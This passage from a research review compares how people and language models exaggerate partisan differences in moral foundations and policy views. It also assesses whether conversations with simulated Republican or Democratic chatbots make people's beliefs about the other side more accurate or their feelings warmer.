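The pooled gaps from the 2012 experiment imply a γ of about 0.74 for people. Jeoung and colleagues report values from −0.33 to 0.90 for their six models on the MFQ, with only Qwen2.5 above 0.74. These values aren't directly comparable with the human one, because they come from the models' answers about Republicans alone, averaged over the foundations, while the human value comes from the gap between the two groups. Applying the human calculation to the models' exaggeration factors of 1.6 to 2.8 gives a γ of 0.3 to 0.9. By this measure, Gemini and Qwen2.5 exaggerate slightly more than people, and the other four models exaggerate less.

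The human value is just as uncertain. It falls to 0.5 when the Project Implicit visitors are used as the standard and rises to 1.1 when the national survey is used. Bordalo and colleagues, who analysed individual items from the same experiment, found only 0.35 for beliefs about conservatives. Three of the six published model values are higher than that. People and models are therefore in the same range on moral foundations, and we cannot tell from these data which exaggerate more.

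Another difference is that people made predictions about liberals and conservatives, while the models made theirs about the two parties. This probably matters little, because the real gaps were nearly equal, at 0.57 points between the ideological groups and 0.55 between the partisans. The age of the human predictions may matter more. They date from 2012 or earlier, and if people's stereotypes have become more exaggerated since then, the human figure is too low for a fair comparison with models trained on newer text.

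The next table shows how much people and four of the models overstated the gap on each foundation, in points. The human figures use the website's visitors as the standard.

| Foundation | People | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 1.28 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
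| Authority | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Purity | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

People overstated every gap by about the same amount, whether the real gap was narrow, as on loyalty, or wide, as on purity. The models' errors varied much more. Gemini overstated the authority gap by 1.32 points and the purity gap by only 0.30, and three of the four models made their smallest error on purity. A model that had simply copied the human stereotype would have exaggerated the purity gap about as much as the others. People's errors are less even when measured against the national survey, ranging from about 0.5 to 1.2 points.

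### Why policy questions look different

The comparison on policy questions is more direct, because people and models placed the same two parties on the same scales. People's exaggeration factor was 1.4, while the models' factors were between 2.0 and 3.4. The results differ from those on the MFQ mainly because people exaggerated less on policy than on moral questions, where their factor was about 2.5. People may know the parties' positions on health insurance better than they know what either side thinks about purity. The samples also differ, since liberals, who exaggerated most, made up over half of the participants in the moral experiment, while the election surveys sample the whole country.

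On eight of the ten policy questions, people overstated the gap by 0.2 to 0.6 points, so here too they added a fairly steady amount. GPT-3.5 overstated it by more than 1.5 points on nine of the ten. Its largest errors were also on different questions from people's. On government aid to Black Americans, real Democrats and Republicans differed by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale. People estimated a difference of 1.33 points, and GPT-3.5 estimated 4.88. On abortion, people made a larger error than GPT-3.5 did. Llama 2's errors matched people's somewhat better, but the correlation across the ten questions was still only about 0.3.

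### Which group do they misjudge?

People exaggerated how much liberals and conservatives differ on the relevance of harm by underestimating how relevant conservatives consider it. Three of the four models in the table above also exaggerated the gap on harm, but by overestimating how much harm matters to Democrats.

The models differed on fairness. GPT-3.5 and Gemini underestimated Republicans' concern by about half a point, in line with the human stereotype, while GPT-4 slightly overestimated it. The conservative biographies that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested also scored higher than real conservatives on harm and fairness. Models often repeat the human stereotype that conservatives care intensely about authority and loyalty, but they seldom repeat the stereotype that conservatives lack compassion. GPT-3's uncharitable conservative persona is an exception.

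Models may attribute compassion to almost everyone. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT models' estimates of the average person's moral values in 48 countries with a survey of 93,198 people. The models tended to overestimate concern about care (the survey's term for harm) and underestimate concern about purity. The study covers nations, not political groups, but the same tendency would explain why simulated conservatives rarely seem callous.

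### What would a Republican see in an inkblot?

Moral and policy questions have familiar partisan answers, which a model could have read many times in exaggerated form. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) avoided this problem by using four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, which have no agreed meaning. For each image, respondents named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that it brought to mind. One group of 300 answered for themselves about four images each. Another 300 predicted what Democrats and Republicans would say about two images each. Zhao and colleagues ran the same test for men and women, extroverts and introverts, city and country people, and morning and night people.

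Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters. The models answered as a member of each group, after a prompt such as "You are a Republican", and separately predicted the groups' answers. The researchers then used each model as a classifier to label each list of seven answers as coming from a Democrat or a Republican. The table shows how often the labels were correct, where 50 percent is chance.

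| Source of the answers | Own answers, GPT-4o mini guessing | Predictions, GPT-4o mini guessing | Own answers, Llama guessing | Predictions, Llama guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.3% | 65.0% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 90.4% | 54.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 64.0% | 79.3% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

The classifiers could not tell real Democrats' answers from real Republicans', and they did only moderately well on people's predictions of what each party would say. GPT-4o mini's Democratic and Republican personas were nearly as hard to tell apart as real people. When the same model predicted what each party would say, the classifiers identified the party correctly about nine times in ten.

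Zhao and colleagues call the human error "stereotype exaggeration" and the models' error "stereotype hallucination". They think people exaggerated weak but real tendencies, while the models made up differences. As evidence, they mapped the answers by meaning. People's predictions stayed close to people's own answers, while GPT-4o mini's predictions often formed separate clusters far from its own answers.

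For politics, the two labels overstate the contrast between models and people. If real Democrats and Republicans see the same things in an inkblot, people who predicted a difference also made it up, though theirs was less stark. Chance-level guessing doesn't prove that the real answers are alike, because the classifiers had no training on real answers and could only use their existing associations with each party. They would miss any real difference that didn't fit those associations. For the same reason, GPT-4o mini may have sorted its own predictions especially well. But Llama also sorted GPT-4o mini's predictions far better than people's, so this cannot explain the whole result.

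The instructions also encouraged exaggeration. Before making predictions, people read a false statement that research had found significant differences between the two groups, and Zhao and colleagues write that the models received the same prompts. The prediction task also asked about both parties, which encourages contrasting them, while the persona prompt named only one. Either difference could account for some of the rise from 50 to 90 percent in GPT-4o mini's results, so the switch from speaking as a Republican to speaking about Republicans may not explain all of it.

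Zhao and colleagues also showed GPT-4o mini what a particular person had said about three images and had it predict that person's answer to a fourth. Its answers varied more than those of the label personas, but still resembled one another more than real people's did. The researchers put participants' answers in the prompt without retraining the model, although the paper's abstract says that the models continued to hallucinate stereotypes even when "fine-tuned" on those answers. They did this only when the model was simulating a person's own answers, a task in which it correctly gave Democrats and Republicans similar answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether real answers would correct the model's predictions about the parties.

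The inkblot images also have no moral content. The models' moral stereotypes mostly exaggerate real differences rather than invent them. The inkblot results are more relevant to new moral questions on which nobody has surveyed liberals and conservatives. For example, a model asked how conservatives would judge an unfamiliar technology might predict a clear partisan divide where none exists.

### Personas with a life story

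Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, got answers much closer to people's by giving models a long life story. They wanted personas that answer as members of a group do, not as outsiders imagine they would. They tested this with questions on which partisans misjudge each other, because a faithful simulation of a Republican should share real Republicans' mistakes about Democrats.

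Kang and colleagues started with base models because chat models tended to write similar stories about young professionals in technology. The base model played the interviewee in an oral-history interview of up to ten questions, the first of which asked for the person's life story. The model's input for each answer included the earlier questions and answers. A second model rejected any answer that contradicted the story so far or contained stray text such as computer code. Ten-question interviews averaged about 2,100 words, and the researchers produced around 40,000 of them. They gave each simulated person a demographic survey and selected those who matched the human participants in the study they wanted to repeat.

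This avoids a weakness of the biographies that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues wrote, because nobody chose the details for being typical of one side. But the interview includes direct questions about the person's political views, and about race and vaccination, so the model did not have to infer the person's politics from their childhood and job.

Kang and colleagues used three existing surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey (2022), Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality, intelligence and open-mindedness. The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's supporters and its opponents rate it. In another survey, Braley and colleagues (2023) asked whether each party's supporters would undermine democracy to help their own side, for example by reducing the number of polling stations in areas that favour the other party. The subversion gap is the difference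 between what opponents expect of a party's supporters and what those supporters expect of themselves.

The last survey, by Moore-Berg and colleagues (2020), concerned what partisans think the other side thinks. Participants rated both parties and guessed how members of the other party had rated both. The meta-perception gap is the difference between the guessed and actual ratings. Participants overestimated how extremely their opponents felt about both parties. A Republican, for instance, would overestimate how much Democrats disliked Republicans.

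Kang and colleagues compared the life stories with several other methods. The simplest gave the model either a list of demographic questions and answers or a short description that began "You are". *Anthology*, an earlier method, used a shorter life story written in reply to a single question. In the generative-agent method, simulated experts such as a psychologist first wrote notes on the life story, and GPT-4o used the notes to predict the person's answers. The table gives the gaps listed for Republicans, with the lowest and highest results for methods that Kang and colleagues tried on five base models.

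| Method | Hostility gap | Subversion gap | Meta-perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.61 | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| Long interview | 0.94 to 1.32 | 0.16 to 0.37 | 1.01 to 2.72 |
| Shorter life story | 0.60 to 1.01 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 0.72 to 2.13 |
| Short description | 0.32 to 0.63 | 0.13 to 0.24 | −1.51 to 3.32 |
| Demographic list | 0.09 to 0.59 | 0.13 to 0.33 | −0.77 to 4.50 |
| GPT-4o with expert notes | 1.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

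The long interviews produced a hostility gap closer to people's than any other method used with the base models, but it was still 18 to 42 percent too small. The shorter life stories came closer than the long interviews to people's subversion gap for Republicans with three of the five models, although the long interviews did better for Democrats with all five.

The meta-perception results are the best evidence that a life story can reduce exaggeration. With only a demographic list, two Qwen models produced gaps of about 4.5 points, nearly four times the human gap. The long interviews cut these gaps to 2.72 and 1.06 points. They also corrected the direction of the error in Llama 3.1, which was reversed when the model had only a list or a short description.

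GPT-4o's hostility and subversion gaps were fairly close to the human ones, but its answers varied only a little more than half as much as people's, so its standardized gaps for Republicans were about 1.7 and 2.3 times the human values. Comparing GPT-4o with the other models doesn't isolate the effect of the interviews, because GPT-4o is a chat model and the others are base models. Tests within a single base model, Mistral-Small, are more informative. On the Moore-Berg questions, longer interviews brought its distribution of answers closer to the human one. The check for contradictions also brought it closer, reducing the distance by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans.

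Whether the life stories gave the models an insider's point of view is less clear. An outsider's stereotype should overstate hostility, since people think the other side dislikes them more than it does, but the simple prompts understated it in every base model. Those prompts seem to have failed mainly because the models barely reacted to them. The improvement on that survey may therefore show only that a long story keeps a base model in its role more consistently. None of the surveys measured the five foundations, so it is also unknown whether a life story would make a simulated conservative's moral profile more like that of real conservatives.

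### Insiders and outsiders

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) directly compared personas with members of a group and with outsiders. The study involved 3,200 people and 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Members answered open questions for themselves, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and four models, including GPT-4, answered from a member's perspective. The researchers measured whether each model answer was closer to the most similar member answer or to the most similar outsider answer. They repeated the comparison with five other measures.

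The results depended on the group and the question. When models were asked what it is like to belong to a group, their answers as a White person were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political topics such as immigration and health care, personas of women, Generation Z, non-binary people and people with impaired vision resembled outsiders' imitations in 26 to 32 of 48 comparisons, but White personas did so in only 15. The researchers found no such effect when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

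Speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said it couldn't fully see images of the crowds at the border. An outsider's imitation can look like this because a sighted writer may assume that blindness shapes a person's view of immigration, while a blind person has little reason to mention their blindness when discussing the topic.

Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. Writers seldom state their own identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" is often written by someone who isn't blind. They tested the idea by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because people's names often appear with their own writing. The names brought the Black personas' answers closer to those of Black participants, with some exceptions, but helped less with White personas.

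None of the 16 groups is political, so the explanation may not fully apply to liberal and conservative personas. Conservatives often call themselves conservative in print, including in publications written by and for them, so a model's training data contains many examples of insiders using the label. But conservatives also exaggerate their own side's views, so a persona could sound like conservatives writing about conservatives and still be a stereotype.

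### Self-report or stereotype?

A political persona's moral answers are better read as a stereotype than as a self-report, unless someone has checked them against the group's own answers. This is true even when the prompt has the model answer in the first person as a member of the group. GPT-4o's personas in the Moral Machine experiment and the biographical personas in Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' study all answered this way, and both sets exaggerated the political gap.

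GPT-4o mini's answers about inkblots are the main evidence on the other side. When it answered as a Democrat or a Republican, it showed no partisan difference, much like real people, but when it predicted partisans' answers, it predicted a large difference. This is probably because "You are a Republican" suggests a great deal about respect for authority but nothing familiar about inkblots. If so, answering as a party member keeps a model from stereotyping only on subjects that the stereotype barely covers, and the MFQ's subjects are not among them.

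A version of Wang and colleagues' design that used the MFQ could settle much of this. Conservatives would answer for themselves, liberals and conservatives would both predict a typical conservative's answers, and a model would do both tasks on the same items. This would show whether the conservative persona's answers are closest to conservatives' own answers, conservatives' predictions or liberals' predictions.

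Even if personas produce stereotypes, researchers should not use them to find out what stereotypes people hold. A psychologist who replaced the participants in the 2012 experiment with GPT-4 would have found an exaggerated gap of roughly the same size, but would have missed the participants' largest mistake, which was to greatly underestimate how much conservatives care about suffering.

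## Do conversations with simulated opponents correct misperceptions?

A conversation with a simulated opponent can make people's beliefs about the other side more accurate even if the simulation exaggerates, as long as their initial beliefs were further from the truth than the simulation. In the main experiment, Democrats who talked to a simulated Republican for ten minutes became better at guessing real Republicans' attitudes to the environment. In related experiments, such conversations also made people feel warmer towards the other party, but most of this effect disappeared within a week. Nobody seems to have tested whether these conversations correct beliefs about the five moral foundations.

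### When an inaccurate persona helps

Real conservatives averaged 3.43 on the relevance of harm, but people guessed 2.46, which is 0.97 points too low. Suppose a listener with that guess talks to a conservative persona and moves halfway towards its answers. If the persona averages 2.90, which is still 0.53 points too low, the listener ends up at 2.68 and the error falls to 0.75 points. If the persona averages 2.00, the listener ends up at 2.23 and the error grows to 1.20 points.

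The general rule is:

new error = (1 − w) × old error + w × persona's error

Here w is the share of the distance that the listener moves. If both errors are in the same direction, the new error lies between them, so the listener becomes more accurate only if the persona's error is smaller than the listener's original error.

If the persona and the listener err in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel, so even a persona that is less accurate than the listener can help. A persona that averaged 4.90 on harm would be 1.47 points too high, but a listener who moved halfway towards it would end up at 3.68, which is 0.25 points too high. A listener who moved all the way would be less accurate than before.

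The same persona could therefore correct one belief and worsen another. The conservative biography personas that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested scored higher than real conservatives on harm, so they might correct the belief that conservatives lack compassion. On the authority judgements, however, real conservatives averaged 3.58, people guessed 4.08, and the personas averaged about 4.6. If people moved their guess halfway towards the personas' average, their error would increase from 0.50 to 0.76 points.

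This rule simplifies what happens in a conversation. Listeners hear arguments and anecdotes instead of averages, and they may decide that the persona is unusual and that they can learn little from it about other conservatives.

### How the partisan bots were made

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, a July 2026 paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports five experiments with a total of 3,960 American partisans. In the second and third experiments, the chatbot was GPT-4o with a short label persona. Its prompt described it as an American consumer who identified as a Republican or a Democrat, without giving it any positions to defend, and instructed it to answer questions honestly and talk as normal people do.

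The last two experiments used GPT-5.2-mini and a much longer prompt. This told the bot not to pretend to be human, to explain its beliefs through concrete stories, to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, and to be willing to admit where its own side was wrong. The paper says that its bots represent typical partisans and are not designed to defy stereotypes. This description fits the short prompt, but it fits the longer one less well, because a Republican who readily admits his party's mistakes defies many Democrats' stereotype of Republicans.

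### Did people's beliefs become more accurate?

Only the second experiment measured accuracy. The 500 partisans described earlier guessed the other party's answers to six questions about green consumption. They then spent ten minutes asking a bot simulating a member of that party about environmental policy, and guessed again. The researchers also asked the bots the same six questions and calculated each bot's average answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the numbers 1 to 5.

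| Party being judged | Real average | Other party's first guess | Bot's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented. The gap between the bots was about 1.5 points, roughly 3.5 times the real gap of 0.42. But the participants' guesses about each other imply an even larger gap of 1.80 points, 4.3 times the real one.

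The bot could help Democrats because it was more accurate than they were about Republicans' concern for the environment. It understated that concern by about 0.65 points, while Democrats had understated it by 1.57. After the conversation, the average size of an individual Democrat's error fell from 1.68 to 1.05 points.

Republicans improved too, but their improvement is harder to explain. The paper's explanation is that a guide only has to be less wrong than the learner. Yet the Democratic bot was 0.43 points too high, while Republicans' average guess was only 0.19 points too low. The bot could still help because its error was in the opposite direction, and because guesses that were too high and too low partly cancelled out in the Republican average. Individual Republicans were wrong by 0.70 points on average, which is more than the bot was, and this fell to 0.54 after the conversation.

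The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have another cause, such as people guessing more carefully the second time or realising that the researchers expected them to change their answers. Some evidence suggests that the content of the conversation mattered for Democrats, whose accuracy improved more when the bot's messages were closer in meaning to the six questions. But the correlation was only 0.19, and Republicans showed no such pattern. The researchers advise more caution about the gains in accuracy than about the gains in warmth.

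Participants may have heard a milder version of each party than the bots' survey answers suggest. The researchers coded only 1.5 percent of the bots' messages as reinforcing a stereotype of the party. A model can therefore give exaggerated answers to a questionnaire and still sound moderate in conversation.

### Effects on hostility

The other experiments measured how people felt about the opposing party or whether they were willing to talk to its members. The table gives warmth in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

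| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 608 from both parties | Talking to a human opponent | Less reluctance to talk to a bot |
| 2 | 500 from both parties | Their own ratings before the chat | 4.3 points warmer |
| 3 | 679 Democrats | A chat about cats and dogs, or a video game | 12 points warmer than either |
| 4 | 1,069 from both parties | A chat about cats and dogs | 67% chose to talk to a real opponent, compared with 61% |
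| 5 | 1,104 Democrats | A chat about cats and dogs | 9.8 points warmer at once, 1.0 a week later |

In the first experiment, participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period of writing about their own death. On average, they found talking to a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of this writing, and talking to a bot as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes. The medians were only 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so replacing the person with a bot made little difference for the typical participant. Most of the difference in the averages comes from a minority who strongly disliked the idea of talking to a person.

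The third experiment shows that chatting with a polite bot is not enough to make people warmer towards their opponents. Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot rated Republicans at 17.0, almost exactly the same as Democrats who had played Space Invaders. Democrats who had talked to the Republican bot rated Republicans at 29.2.

The researchers argue that the bots worked mainly by contradicting stereotypes. They had GPT-5.4-mini rate how much the bot did this in each conversation, from 1 to 5. The partisan bots averaged 2.83, compared with 1.33 for the bots that discussed cats and dogs. However, the researchers instructed the model to give a 1 to any bot that did not represent a social group, so the bots that discussed cats and dogs were almost certain to score low.

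The second experiment offers better evidence, at least for Democrats. Those whose guesses improved more also tended to become warmer towards Republicans, with a correlation of 0.22. Republicans also became warmer, by about 3.5 points, but the correlation among them was −0.01, so more accurate beliefs don't seem to explain why their feelings changed.

A week after the fifth experiment, the remaining difference of 1.0 point was not statistically significant. A rank-based analysis did show a small lasting effect, about a fifth of the original. The researchers also combined these results with a follow-up of the third experiment and again found a small effect, mainly among stronger partisans, but they had not planned that analysis in advance. They did not measure accuracy again after a week, so it is unknown whether the corrected beliefs lasted longer than the warmth.

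### Can environmental attitudes stand in for moral ones?

Conversations with simulated opponents can correct misperceptions only in part. Some of the six questions are close to the harm foundation, such as whether it is important to respondents that the products they use do not harm the environment. Others are about shopping habits or whether respondents would describe themselves as environmentally responsible.

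Democrats' error on these questions resembles the largest error in the 2012 experiment, which was to underestimate how much conservatives care about suffering. The result is therefore some reason to expect that a persona could correct that belief too. It is much weaker evidence about authority and purity, where people overestimate conservatives' concern and a persona may overestimate it even more.

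The real averages may also be inflated, because most people like to think of themselves as responsible consumers. A Democrat who guesses low may be thinking of what Republicans buy or how they vote, while Republicans are describing their good intentions. Some of the 1.57-point error could come from this difference.

### Opponents told to agree

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to vary a speaker's party and opinion independently. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose a political issue and write down their position. Each participant then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that represented either their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them.

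The prompt told the model to hold the views typically associated with its party, but also specified whether it should agree with the participant. The bot's first message had to begin "From the viewpoint of many" Republicans or Democrats. A Republican bot could tell a Democrat that many Republicans shared her view of abortion, whether or not this was true. When the bot had to disagree, the prompt also stated that people overestimate agreement within their own party and underestimate agreement with the other one, and told the model to change this misperception.

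These bots therefore show how people respond to an opponent with an assigned opinion, not whether a model's own portrayal of a Republican is accurate enough to help. The table compares their effects with those of talking to a bot that shared the participant's party and opinion. Distance is how far participants thought a party's position was from their own, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Bot | Warmth towards other party | Distance from other party | Distance from own party |
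|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agreed | +4.3 | −11.3 | +1.0 |
| Opponent who disagreed | +2.3 | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| Own party, disagreed | +0.9 | −2.2 | +5.4 |

The simulated opponent that disagreed is the closest to an ordinary persona. It did not significantly change how far away people thought the other party was, and its effect on warmth is doubtful. Only 63 percent of the people who talked to it realised that it mostly disagreed with them. When Kim, Seckin and colleagues included only participants who had recognised their bot's stance, the effect on warmth fell to 0.7 points and was no longer significant.

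The opponent who agreed had a much larger effect, but we cannot tell whether it made people's beliefs more accurate, because participants had written their own statements and nobody had surveyed Democrats and Republicans about each one. The fall of 11.3 points could have corrected an exaggerated belief or created a false impression of agreement. Participants rated these bots below the middle of the scale for how accurately they represented the party.

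At the follow-up, at least four weeks later, the agreeing opponent's effect on warmth had almost vanished. Participants who had talked to that opponent still placed the other party 4.6 points closer than the comparison group did, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The only effect that clearly lasted was that people whose own party's bot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party.

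### Telling people the true figures

Researchers can also correct misperceptions without a persona by telling people what their opponents said in surveys. This avoids the risk that a persona will exaggerate the opponents' views, but people who revise their beliefs about their opponents do not always change their other attitudes.

*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which participants accepted corrections about how far the other party supported undemocratic practices, but their own support for such practices stayed the same. Other participants accepted false statistics that made their opponents look worse than they had thought, but did not become more hostile or more supportive of political violence.

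The false statistics resemble what a very exaggerated persona might tell its listener. If people respond to the persona as they did to the statistics, the persona could make their beliefs less accurate without making them more hostile. An experiment that measured only warmth would miss this harm, which is a reason to measure accuracy as well.

Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) report that correcting misperceptions of the other party reduced support for undemocratic practices among 534 state legislators (*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*). But Druckman (2023) found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information (*Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*). People who talk to a simulated moderate Republican will probably encounter competing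 information when they next follow the news.

Hostility has generally been easier to reduce than anti-democratic attitudes. In a large experiment summarised by the University of Rochester, 23 of 25 interventions reduced hostility between partisans, by up to 10.5 points, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. Kim, Seckin and colleagues found that their chatbots had no effect on support for either, though few participants expressed much support to begin with.

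The reductions in hostility seldom last. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 studies and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. The simulated opponents in the synthetic contact experiments initially improved warmth by 4.3 to 12 points, mostly more than this average, but the effects do not seem to have lasted longer.

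Neither chatbot paper compared its conversations with simply telling people the true figures. That comparison would show whether a conversation corrects beliefs better than the figures alone, or only makes people feel warmer toward their opponents. For moral beliefs, researchers could give one group the real MFQ averages, have another talk to a conservative persona, and test both groups' guesses of those averages immediately and a month later.
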